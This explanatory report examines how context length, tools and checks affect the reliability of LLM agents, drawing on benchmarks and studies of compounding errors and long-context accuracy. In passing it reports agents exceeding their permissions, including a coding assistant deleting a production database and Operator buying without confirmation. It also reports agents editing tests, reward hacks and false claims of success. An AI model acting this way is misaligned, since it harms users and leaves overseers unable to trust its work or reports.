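# How context length, tool access and verification loops affect the reliability of LLM agents

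## What an LLM agent is and how its reliability is measured

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again, until the run ends. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, companies use them for customer service, and AI laboratories use them for parts of their own research. Most agents follow the ReAct pattern of 2023. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a survey of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes this pattern as a cycle of thought, action and observation.

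An agent that finishes a task on one run may fail the same task on the next. This is partly because of the model, which most builders cannot change. The other causes that builders can change are the information the model has as it works, the tools it can call, and the checks its work must pass.

### One task through the loop

Suppose a date-parsing function in a repository fails its leap-year test. A developer asks an agent to fix the function without changing the tests.

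The software around the model is called the harness. It first builds the context, which is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. At the start, the context holds the builder's standing instructions, the developer's request and a description of every tool. A tool is a function the model can call. This agent has tools to read a file, replace text in a file and run a shell command.

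The model only produces text, so it cannot run anything itself. A tool call is text in an agreed format, such as `{"tool": "run_command", "command": "pytest -k leap_year"}`. The harness detects the call, runs the command, and appends both the call and the command's output to the context. It then passes the full context back to the model.

On its second turn, the model has the request, its own first call, and an error message showing that the test expected 29 February and got 1 March. The model calls the file reader on the file named in the error message, and the harness appends several hundred lines of code. On the third turn the model writes an edit, and on the fourth it runs the test again, which passes. On the fifth it writes a short message to the developer without a tool call, which harnesses commonly treat as the end of the run. Harnesses also cut off runs that exceed a limit on time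 or on tokens, the units in which a model reads text (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). The full record of outputs, calls and results is the trajectory, and a five-turn trajectory is very short.

The context grew at every turn, but it cannot exceed the model's context window, the most text the model can take at once. By the fiftieth turn of a harder repair, the request to leave the tests alone is far back in the context, before a large amount of old file contents. The tools limit what the agent can find out and what it can break, since a shell that can run a test can also delete the repository. The only check in this run was the second test run, which the model initiated on its own. The builder could instead have set the harness to run the full test suite after the final message and send any failures back.

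### Three ways to fail

An agent is reliable to the extent that it completes its user's task consistently, across repeated runs and the ordinary variation of real use. An agent asked to fix a date function that fails a leap-year test can produce a wrong result, such as a patch that leaves the test failing or one that fixes leap years but handles the year 1900 incorrectly. It can depart from the task, for instance by rewriting the whole date module or editing the test. It can also report success when the task has failed, for instance by saying that the test passes when the last run showed an error.

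These failures can occur separately. For example, an agent may depart from the task by editing the test but report the edit truthfully. When an agent fails and says so, the developer loses a few minutes, but a false report can do much more harm because nobody goes back to check. A grader that runs the test once at the end will catch a wrong patch, but it will miss an edited test unless it restores the original first, and it doesn't check the agent's final message.

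*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases of failure in real use. In one, a New York City government chatbot gave a wrong result by offering businesses illegal advice. In two others, agents did things their users had not allowed. Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

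Evaluations can separately score whether an agent stays within the limits of its task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces the model of that name, describes a test that gives a model a very hard or unsolvable task and records whether it oversteps the limits set for it. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it comes from a single test run by the company that sells the model.

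Evaluators also need to check for reward hacks, which are runs that satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how METR does this. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspect runs, and then several human reviewers decide how to score them.

### How small errors compound

If a task needs n steps, each depending on the ones before, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time.

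By the same arithmetic, a small improvement in p can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the length of task that succeeds half the time ten times longer, from 69 steps to 693.

The rule rests on assumptions that real agents break:

- Independence. An agent that misreads the date function on turn two will probably write a bad edit on turn three. When errors clump like this, more runs stay entirely clean than p^n predicts, so the rule is too gloomy.
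- A constant error rate. If errors become more frequent as a run goes on, the rule is too rosy.
- No recovery. The rule counts any error as fatal, whereas an agent that sees the test fail again can try another edit. Checks exist to make that happen.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the rule on nine models. It used 10,664 trajectories on four kinds of synthetic task whose answers a program could verify exactly. In 28 of the 36 model-task combinations, the geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop. The other combinations had a threshold, where strong models were nearly perfect up to some length and much worse beyond it.

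On Mittal's most agent-like task, though, success seems to fall faster than geometrically. The agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling an inspection tool at every link. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, succeeded every time at two and four links, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% at sixteen. A constant error rate that gives 87% at eight links would give about 76% at sixteen. The gap is consistent with Mittal's separate finding that the error rate rises during a run. The samples are small (every score for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests fifteen trials each), and most of the models are small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The study is decent evidence that errors compound, but its results are a poor guide to the value of p for a current frontier model.

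### What an average hides

Benchmarks usually report one number, the share of tasks that an agent completed. Very different agents can earn the same number. Take two that both average 50%:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the others | Succeeds half the time on every task |
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| All of 8 runs succeed (pass^8) | 50% | 0.4% |
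| At least 1 of 8 runs succeeds (pass@8) | 50% | 99.6% |

A developer can learn which tasks agent A handles and give it only those. Agent B needs somebody to look at every run.

The two agents differ in pass^k, the chance that all k repeated runs of a task succeed. Rabanser and colleagues credit the measure to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. For a task that succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The better-known pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. Pass@k is appropriate when an easy and trustworthy check can pick out the good run, but it is misleading for an agent that issues refunds. Pass^k has to be computed for each task and then averaged, because raising the overall average success rate to the power k would wrongly give agent A 0.4% as well.

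Real agents fall between A and B. METR evaluated GPT-5, released in 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An average success rate also hides differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of the multi-hour tasks overall, but 79% of the checks on training runs and only a quarter of the complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

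### Time horizons

METR's measure starts from the length of the task. The organisation pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which can take this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h divided by 4^(1/β), so it is always shorter than h.

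The 80% horizon is sometimes much shorter than the compounding rule predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If GPT-5 had made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, as the rule assumes, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. A plausible reason for the difference is that tasks of equal length vary a lot in difficulty, so the agent fails some short ones every time.

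A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Researchers also use "horizon" to mean the number of dependent steps in a task, which this measure does not count.

Published horizon estimates have risen quickly but become less precise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate was imprecise because there were too few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured human times. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

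METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 20 with longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), its main results are that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not say which success rate the work week refers to, and most of the human times in the new task suite are estimates.

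The trend in time horizons looks more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but an error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not represent equal progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

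METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, because an automatic grader has to be able to score them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons projected from benchmarks with internal data from two AI companies. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure the benchmark horizons, which Naam extrapolated from another index, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. It is easier to believe that the projected horizons are longer than those in the companies' data. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

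Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for an agent that will be left unattended. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially. It expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, but this is a guess based on the 50% and 80% curves.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues measure reliability separately from average success. They split it into consistency over repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how limited the harm is when the agent fails). To score the consistency of outcomes, they take each task's success rate p over repeated runs and average (2p − 1)^2 across tasks. Agent A in the table above would score 1 and agent B would score 0. An agent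 that fails every task also scores 1, so this score should be read alongside accuracy.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each task ran five times. The study also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and had the agents report their confidence afterwards.

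Over those 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Recent models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, which is directly relevant to false reports of success.

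The newest models had far fewer safety violations. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look fine in an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues for judging the entire trajectory, because most agent failures are benign and a few are disastrous.

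The newest models in the Princeton study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already behind the frontier, and two benchmarks are limited evidence for a claim about agents in general. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with a single harness and acknowledge that a different one could give a qualitatively different reliability profile.

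## How longer input changes a model's accuracy

Over a long run, an agent's context may grow to a hundred thousand tokens or more. Researchers usually study the effect of that much text outside the agent loop, by giving the model one long input and one question, then comparing its answer with the one it gives when the input is short. Accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, an effect developers call context rot, and this often happens long before the context window is full.

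A model's accuracy on long input depends on where the needed fact appears, whether other text resembles that fact, whether the question shares any words with it, and the length of the input itself.

### How attention spreads over the input

A language model produces one token at a time. For each new token it gives every token already in the context a score for how relevant that token appears. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and draws information from each token in proportion to its weight. This mechanism is called attention. If token i has score s_i, its weight is

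w_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

A model's attention weights add up to 1, so every token added to the input takes some weight from the others. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that long inputs cause problems because the model has to divide its attention across everything it receives, according to the technology site The Decoder.

Suppose one token carries the needed fact, and its attention score is 10 points higher than that of each of n unrelated tokens. Its attention weight is then e^10 / (e^10 + n), which is 96% with 1,000 unrelated tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. To keep the same weight in an input 100 times longer, the token would have to score another 4.6 points higher (the natural logarithm of 100). Text that resembles the fact reduces this weight far more than unrelated text does. A token that scores just one point below the one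 carrying the fact takes as much weight as about 8,100 unrelated tokens.

Real models have many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights, and training can teach them to score a needed fact far more than 10 points above the rest. So the arithmetic is a reason to expect longer input to reduce accuracy, but it can't be used to predict by how much.

### The position of the fact

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on long inputs. Liu and colleagues gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 20 short Wikipedia passages totalling about 3,000 tokens. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system had picked the other 19, which were relevant to the question but didn't answer it. The researchers then changed the position of the answering passage in the list.

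When given 20 passages, one of which contained the answer, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly if that passage came first, 53.8% if it came tenth and 63.2% if it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the right passage came tenth.

The effect varied by model. Claude-1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was, while the smallest Llama 2 model was mostly more accurate when the passage was near the end of the input.

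Later evidence that position matters is weaker still. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma makes a database for retrieving documents to give a model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs work badly. Even so, its researchers found no notable difference when they placed a fact at 11 different positions in a long document. Position did matter when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word containing a single different word. Models were more likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early.

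The advice to put key instructions at the start and end of the context suited some models from 2023. Following it probably does no harm, but current models are unlikely to ignore the middle in particular.

### Text that resembles the answer

The standard test of long inputs is called "needle in a haystack". The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long document about something else (the haystack) and asks the model to find it. Recent models get close to perfect scores, partly because nothing else in the document looks like an answer.

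Chroma made the test harder by adding distractors. In one version, the hidden sentence gave the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. Each distractor changed a detail: one gave a professor's advice, another the classmate's worst advice, and a third a high school classmate's advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops in longer documents.

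When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. This difference matters in an agent, which can search again if the model reports that it hasn't found the answer.

Distractors are especially likely when a search tool supplies the text, because the tool picks passages that resemble the query, including some that don't contain the answer. *UNREAL* (2026) describes a test in which the passage with the answer was always present and only the other passages varied. Passages picked by a retrieval system lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of passages grew.

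The largest accuracy losses come from a deliberately hard test in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026). Models had to search a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, for five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. A second version added eight decoys, each a sorted run of five with one pair swapped. A third version placed the same kind of decoys close to the target instead of scattering them through the list.

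| Model, at high reasoning effort | No decoys | Decoys scattered | Decoys near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

Eight decoys in a list of about 26,000 strings sharply reduced accuracy, but only when they were far apart. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of nearly sorted runs stands out from the random strings around it, which makes the candidates easy for the model to find and compare. That would explain why all three models scored higher with clustered decoys than with none, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 21 points.

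The near-zero scores are partly an artefact of the setup. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, including reasoning, and most failures came from hitting that limit. Raising it to 128,000 tokens increased GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys from 62% to 92%. However, scores on the harder versions stayed well below those on the basic one at every output limit. Scattered decoys also lowered scores less in lists made from the words of real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%.

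### Questions that share no words with the answer

Needle tests are also easy because the question usually repeats words from the needle. A model asked about the best writing advice from a college classmate can find the needle by matching "writing", "advice" and "classmate". Exact matches tend to get high attention scores.

In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the overlap in wording between the needle and the question. In one item, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. The two sentences have almost no words in common, so the model has to connect them by knowing that Kiasma is in Helsinki.

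Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models whose makers claimed context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, a quarter of the claimed window or less, 11 of the 13 scored below half of their short-input scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The researchers attribute the decline to the attention mechanism, which is less able to find the right passage in a long input when there is no literal match between the question and the passage.

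Chroma fairly objects that 72.4% of the NoLiMa items need outside knowledge, so the benchmark tests knowledge and matching together. This doesn't explain why accuracy declines with longer input, because an item requires the same knowledge, such as where Kiasma is, at 1,000 tokens and at 32,000.

Chroma's own experiment avoids the problem. For each question, Chroma wrote eight needles, ranging from close paraphrases to loosely related sentences, and scored each one's similarity to the question. The better models could answer from all of them when the input was short. As the input grew, accuracy fell faster for needles less similar to the question.

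The same contrast appears in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on a more ordinary question-answering test and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. The paper proposes a change to how the model encodes each token's position, which raised the NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. Part of the loss therefore comes from how the model handles position. Even with the change, the score at 32,000 tokens was about half the score at 4,000.

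In agents' work, an instruction often shares few words with the situation it applies to. Suppose a developer asks an agent to leave the tests alone, and 60,000 tokens later the model considers editing `fixtures/dates.json`, which holds the values the tests expect. The file name has no words in common with the instruction.

### Length on its own

All of these effects make a fact harder to find. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a longer input lowers accuracy even when the model finds everything it needs.

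In one study, researchers split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding into evidence (the facts) and a question, then put filler between the two. To check retrieval separately, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly. That was about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering the problems was 24.2% lower.

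Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still dropped. They then masked the filler, which means that the model's attention skipped it entirely and covered only the evidence and the question. The only difference from the short version was that the question now sat thousands of positions further from the evidence. These are Llama's scores:

| Task | No filler | 7,500 masked tokens | 30,000 masked tokens |
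|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list of 50 | 97.0% | 62.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 82.8% | 66.5% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 46.9% | 41.7% |
| Coding | 57.3% | 35.3% | 7.3% |

Masked tokens get no attention weight, so the thinning of attention in the formula above cannot be the cause here. Du and colleagues point instead to a bias towards certain positions that models learn in training. Distance between the evidence and the question can't fully explain the drop either. With the blank space first and the evidence right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B, another small open model, up to 17.

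Larger commercial models did much better than small open ones when the filler was blank space. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics, 3 in coding and 1 in general knowledge, and made no errors on the addition task. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points in mathematics. Length alone therefore hurt small open models seriously and the best models of early 2025 only mildly. The Claude scores are left out here because two of the published rows are identical, probably through a misprint. The study tested no models from 2026.

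Du and colleagues also tested a simple fix, in which the model recited the relevant evidence and then solved the problem from that recitation alone, in a new and much shorter input. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could already find the facts in the long input, but it used them far better without the filler.

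Chroma made a similar comparison on a more realistic task. It asked each model 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, providing either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model was more accurate with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved accuracy with both versions but did not eliminate the difference. The full histories contain distractors as well as filler, so the experiment does not separate their effects from that of length, but these histories are closer to what an agent faces than blank space is.

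Chroma also found that all 18 models found the needle more often when the haystack's sentences were in random order than when they were in their original order. Chroma's report gives no definite reason for this.

Token count is also a crude measure of how much a model has to deal with, because the number of items matters too. Jain and Velingker kept their list at 128,000 tokens but used shorter strings, so it held 60,000 of them instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%.

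### Long-context scores in 2026

Plain needle tests no longer separate the best models, so AI companies now report harder ones. One of them is GraphWalks, which OpenAI published in 2025. It fills the context with a list of one-way links between nodes, whose names are strings of random-looking characters. A tiny version might have these links:

a3→7f, a3→c1, 7f→09, c1→09, c1→e4

The "parents" task asks for every node that links to a given node. For example, the parents of 09 are 7f and c1. The breadth-first task asks for every node a set number of steps from a starting node. The nodes two steps from a3 are 09 and e4. To answer, the model has to find all the links from a3, then all the links from each node they lead to, and so on, with the links scattered over hundreds of thousands of tokens.

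The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the listed nodes that are right) with recall (the share of the right nodes that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists eight of the ten right nodes and two wrong ones has 80% for both, so its F1 is 80.

These scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is open only to selected partners, and Fable 5 is the same model with extra safeguards for general release.

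| Model | Breadth-first, 256K | Breadth-first, 1M | Parents, 256K | Parents, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

The comparison between companies is rough because OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 itself, while Anthropic reworded the breadth-first question and corrected a scoring flaw for its own models. Outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's million-token runs because the problems are slightly too long for its public service. Both companies have since released newer models, so the best scores today are probably higher.

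The scores still show a large improvement, and the best models are now close to solving the problem of finding exact matches in a long text. In 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble using one passage out of 20 in an input of 3,000 tokens. Mythos 5 can find nearly every link to a node in an input more than 80 times as long, and its score drops by only 2.5 points when the input grows to a million tokens.

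Models are less reliable when they have to follow a chain of links. If a model misses a node at the first step, its answer also omits everything beyond that node, much as errors compound over the steps of an agent's task. As the input grew from 256,000 to a million tokens, the shortfall from a perfect breadth-first score more than doubled for both models, from 8.9 to 20.6 points for Mythos 5 and from 14.1 to 31.9 for Opus 4.8.

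Length may not be responsible for all of that. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input also contains a bigger graph, which would be harder to search regardless of the input's length. The benchmark is a good measure of what a model can do with a full context window, but it doesn't reliably show how much length alone reduces accuracy.

### Why retrieval scores are a poor guide to agents

A retrieval test prompts the model for a particular fact, but during an agent's run the model usually has to recognize without prompting that earlier information applies. For example, when it is about to edit a file, it may need to follow an instruction from 60,000 tokens ago, with no hint of it in the latest command output. A model could recite that instruction perfectly on request and still fail to apply it. Du and colleagues found the same gap between recall and use on much simpler tasks, and warn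 that retrieval tests alone may overstate progress.

In most needle tests, the filler is also unrelated to the question, whereas a coding agent's context may hold four versions of the same function, three of them out of date, and several error messages that differ by one line. The agent produced many of these distractors itself, and they are the kind that lowered accuracy most in the experiments.

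Agents also have advantages that such tests don't allow. An agent with a shell could write a short script to check the strings in Jain and Velingker's list in a fraction of a second. An agent that is unsure what a file contains can read it again, which puts a new copy at the end of the context. A model that scores poorly on a long-context test may therefore be only slightly less reliable as an agent.

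Anthropic's own scores suggest that this happens. The same system card covers DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 tasks in which an agent searches the web and compiles a complete list of answers. Each agent had a budget of a million tokens, and the harness did not summarise anything. Mythos 5 reached an F1 of 94.2 and Opus 4.8 reached 93.1, a difference within the margin of error, although the two were 11 points apart on breadth-first GraphWalks at a million tokens. This single comparison is only suggestive, because both agents scored near the maximum and many of their runs may have ended well short of the budget.

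An agent's context also differs from a test document because the model wrote part of it. That part includes wrong guesses and abandoned plans, and the model rereads all of it before every new action.

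## Why agents lose the task over long runs

By the fiftieth turn of a hard repair, an agent has taken many steps, and its context is long and probably contains several of its own mistakes. Any of these could make it fail. All three grow together in an ordinary run, so watching agents fail doesn't reveal which one is responsible, but each calls for a different fix. If length is the problem, the harness should shorten the context. If the number of steps is the problem, shortening the context won't help, and the agent needs a better model, shorter tasks or checks along the way. If the mistakes are the problem, it matters which parts of the context the harness removes.

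### Many steps or a long context

Mittal's study of compounding errors includes an experiment that tries to separate steps from length. It uses three synthetic tasks that feed the model a series of operations. In one, the model updates several account balances and then reports one of them. In another, it tracks a variable through a series of assignments, with distractors in between. The third asks it to apply edits to a short string in the right order. The nine models worked through between 2 and 32 operations, and Mittal ran every problem under three conditions:

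| Condition | What the model saw | Change in log-odds of success per doubling of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | One operation per turn, with the full history | −0.44 |
| Compressed | One operation per turn, with recent history and a carried-over state | −0.69 |
| Padded | All the operations in a single prompt | −0.40 |

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A slope of −0.44 means that the odds fall by about a third each time the number of operations doubles, and a slope of −0.69 means that they halve. A model that succeeds 80% of the time with two operations would succeed with 32 operations about 41% of the time at the natural slope (−0.44) and 20% at the compressed slope (−0.69).

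Shortening the context made the decline steeper, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003). Scores in the padded condition started lower but declined at about the same rate as in the natural condition. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The compressed condition shortened the context, but it also removed the agent's record of its own work, which the paper describes as a scaffold. The harm from losing that record could have outweighed a benefit from the shorter context. A cleaner test would change only the amount of irrelevant text. The contexts were also short. Thirty-two brief operations and their replies probably come to a few thousand tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about how an agent performs with 100,000 tokens of file contents and error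 messages.

The padded condition is better evidence because the model saw none of its own earlier replies. Its success still fell at nearly the natural rate, so these models seem to struggle with many dependent operations even without a long conversation. However, the comparison left out Mittal's fourth task, following a hidden chain, the only one where the agent chose its own actions. The models are also small or old, and nearly all of them answer without reasoning at length first.

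Mittal also found that average accuracy per step in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. The first error usually came about a third of the way through a run, and agents rarely recovered from it. In 21% of all runs, at least one reply was too malformed for the harness to read as a valid action, and this became more common as tasks got longer.

Some of the fall in accuracy may come from earlier errors carrying forward. If a model gets a balance wrong at step 10, its balance at step 11 will be wrong too, even if it does the eleventh sum correctly. To test whether models get worse at the steps themselves, researchers have to score each step separately from the ones before.

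### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task. The model gets a dictionary of common words, each with a number. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "grape" is −42, the correct totals after receiving "apple" and then "grape" are 17 and −25. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

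All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with invented ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The format and the number of turns stayed the same, so any difference came from the errors. When every earlier answer was correct, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is consistent with an effect of length. The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. When the history contained more errors, accuracy fell in all of these models, including the largest.

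Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text. This is why a few worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's answers, and why a history full of wrong answers works like a set of bad examples.

Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred to their previous answers, which may have protected them. An agent repairing software usually can't ignore its earlier work, so the protection could be weaker in real tasks.

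Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could complete. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Long tasks may always be harder than short ones, but models start to fail at very different lengths.

For models without reasoning, deleting all but the most recent turns improved accuracy, the opposite of Mittal's result. This is probably because the latest total is all the model needs from earlier turns to do the next addition, so the older turns could only supply bad examples. Mittal's compressed condition seems to have removed work the model still needed. Cutting the context can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the model still needs what is removed.

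It is harder to say how often self-conditioning affects real agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game). They acknowledge these judgements are subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do, and a clean history would not help then.

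### Old tasks that the agent resumes

Correct work can also mislead an agent if it belongs to another task. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, tested this with agents that browse live websites. They split each of 56 tasks into two parts, the second of which depended on the first. For example, an agent might look for hotels near an airport and later be asked for restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

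With no inserted tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 44.4% of the second parts and o4-mini 46.2%. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 completed 2.7% and o4-mini, the only model tested that reasons at length first, completed 21.2%. This table shows how runs ended, averaged over the different context lengths:

| Outcome | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 31% | 14% | 34% |
| Repeated itself until it ran out of steps | 17% | 44% | 43% |
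| Ran out of steps without repeating itself | 35% | 33% | 19% |
| Stopped early with the task unfinished | 16% | 7% | 3% |

Agents that failed to return to the right website mostly carried on with the last inserted task. One agent had to find a park map for Six Flags in Mexico, but the latest record in its context was a search for restaurants on Yelp, so it went on looking for restaurants. In the worst case, an agent reported success because it treated the inserted task as its own. Agents had standing instructions to notice when they were stuck in a loop and try something else, but most kept repeating the same action.

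In 37% of its runs, o4-mini returned to the correct website but still failed the task. One agent retained the goal of searching for cruises on a particular company's site but lost the route, ran a general search and stopped.

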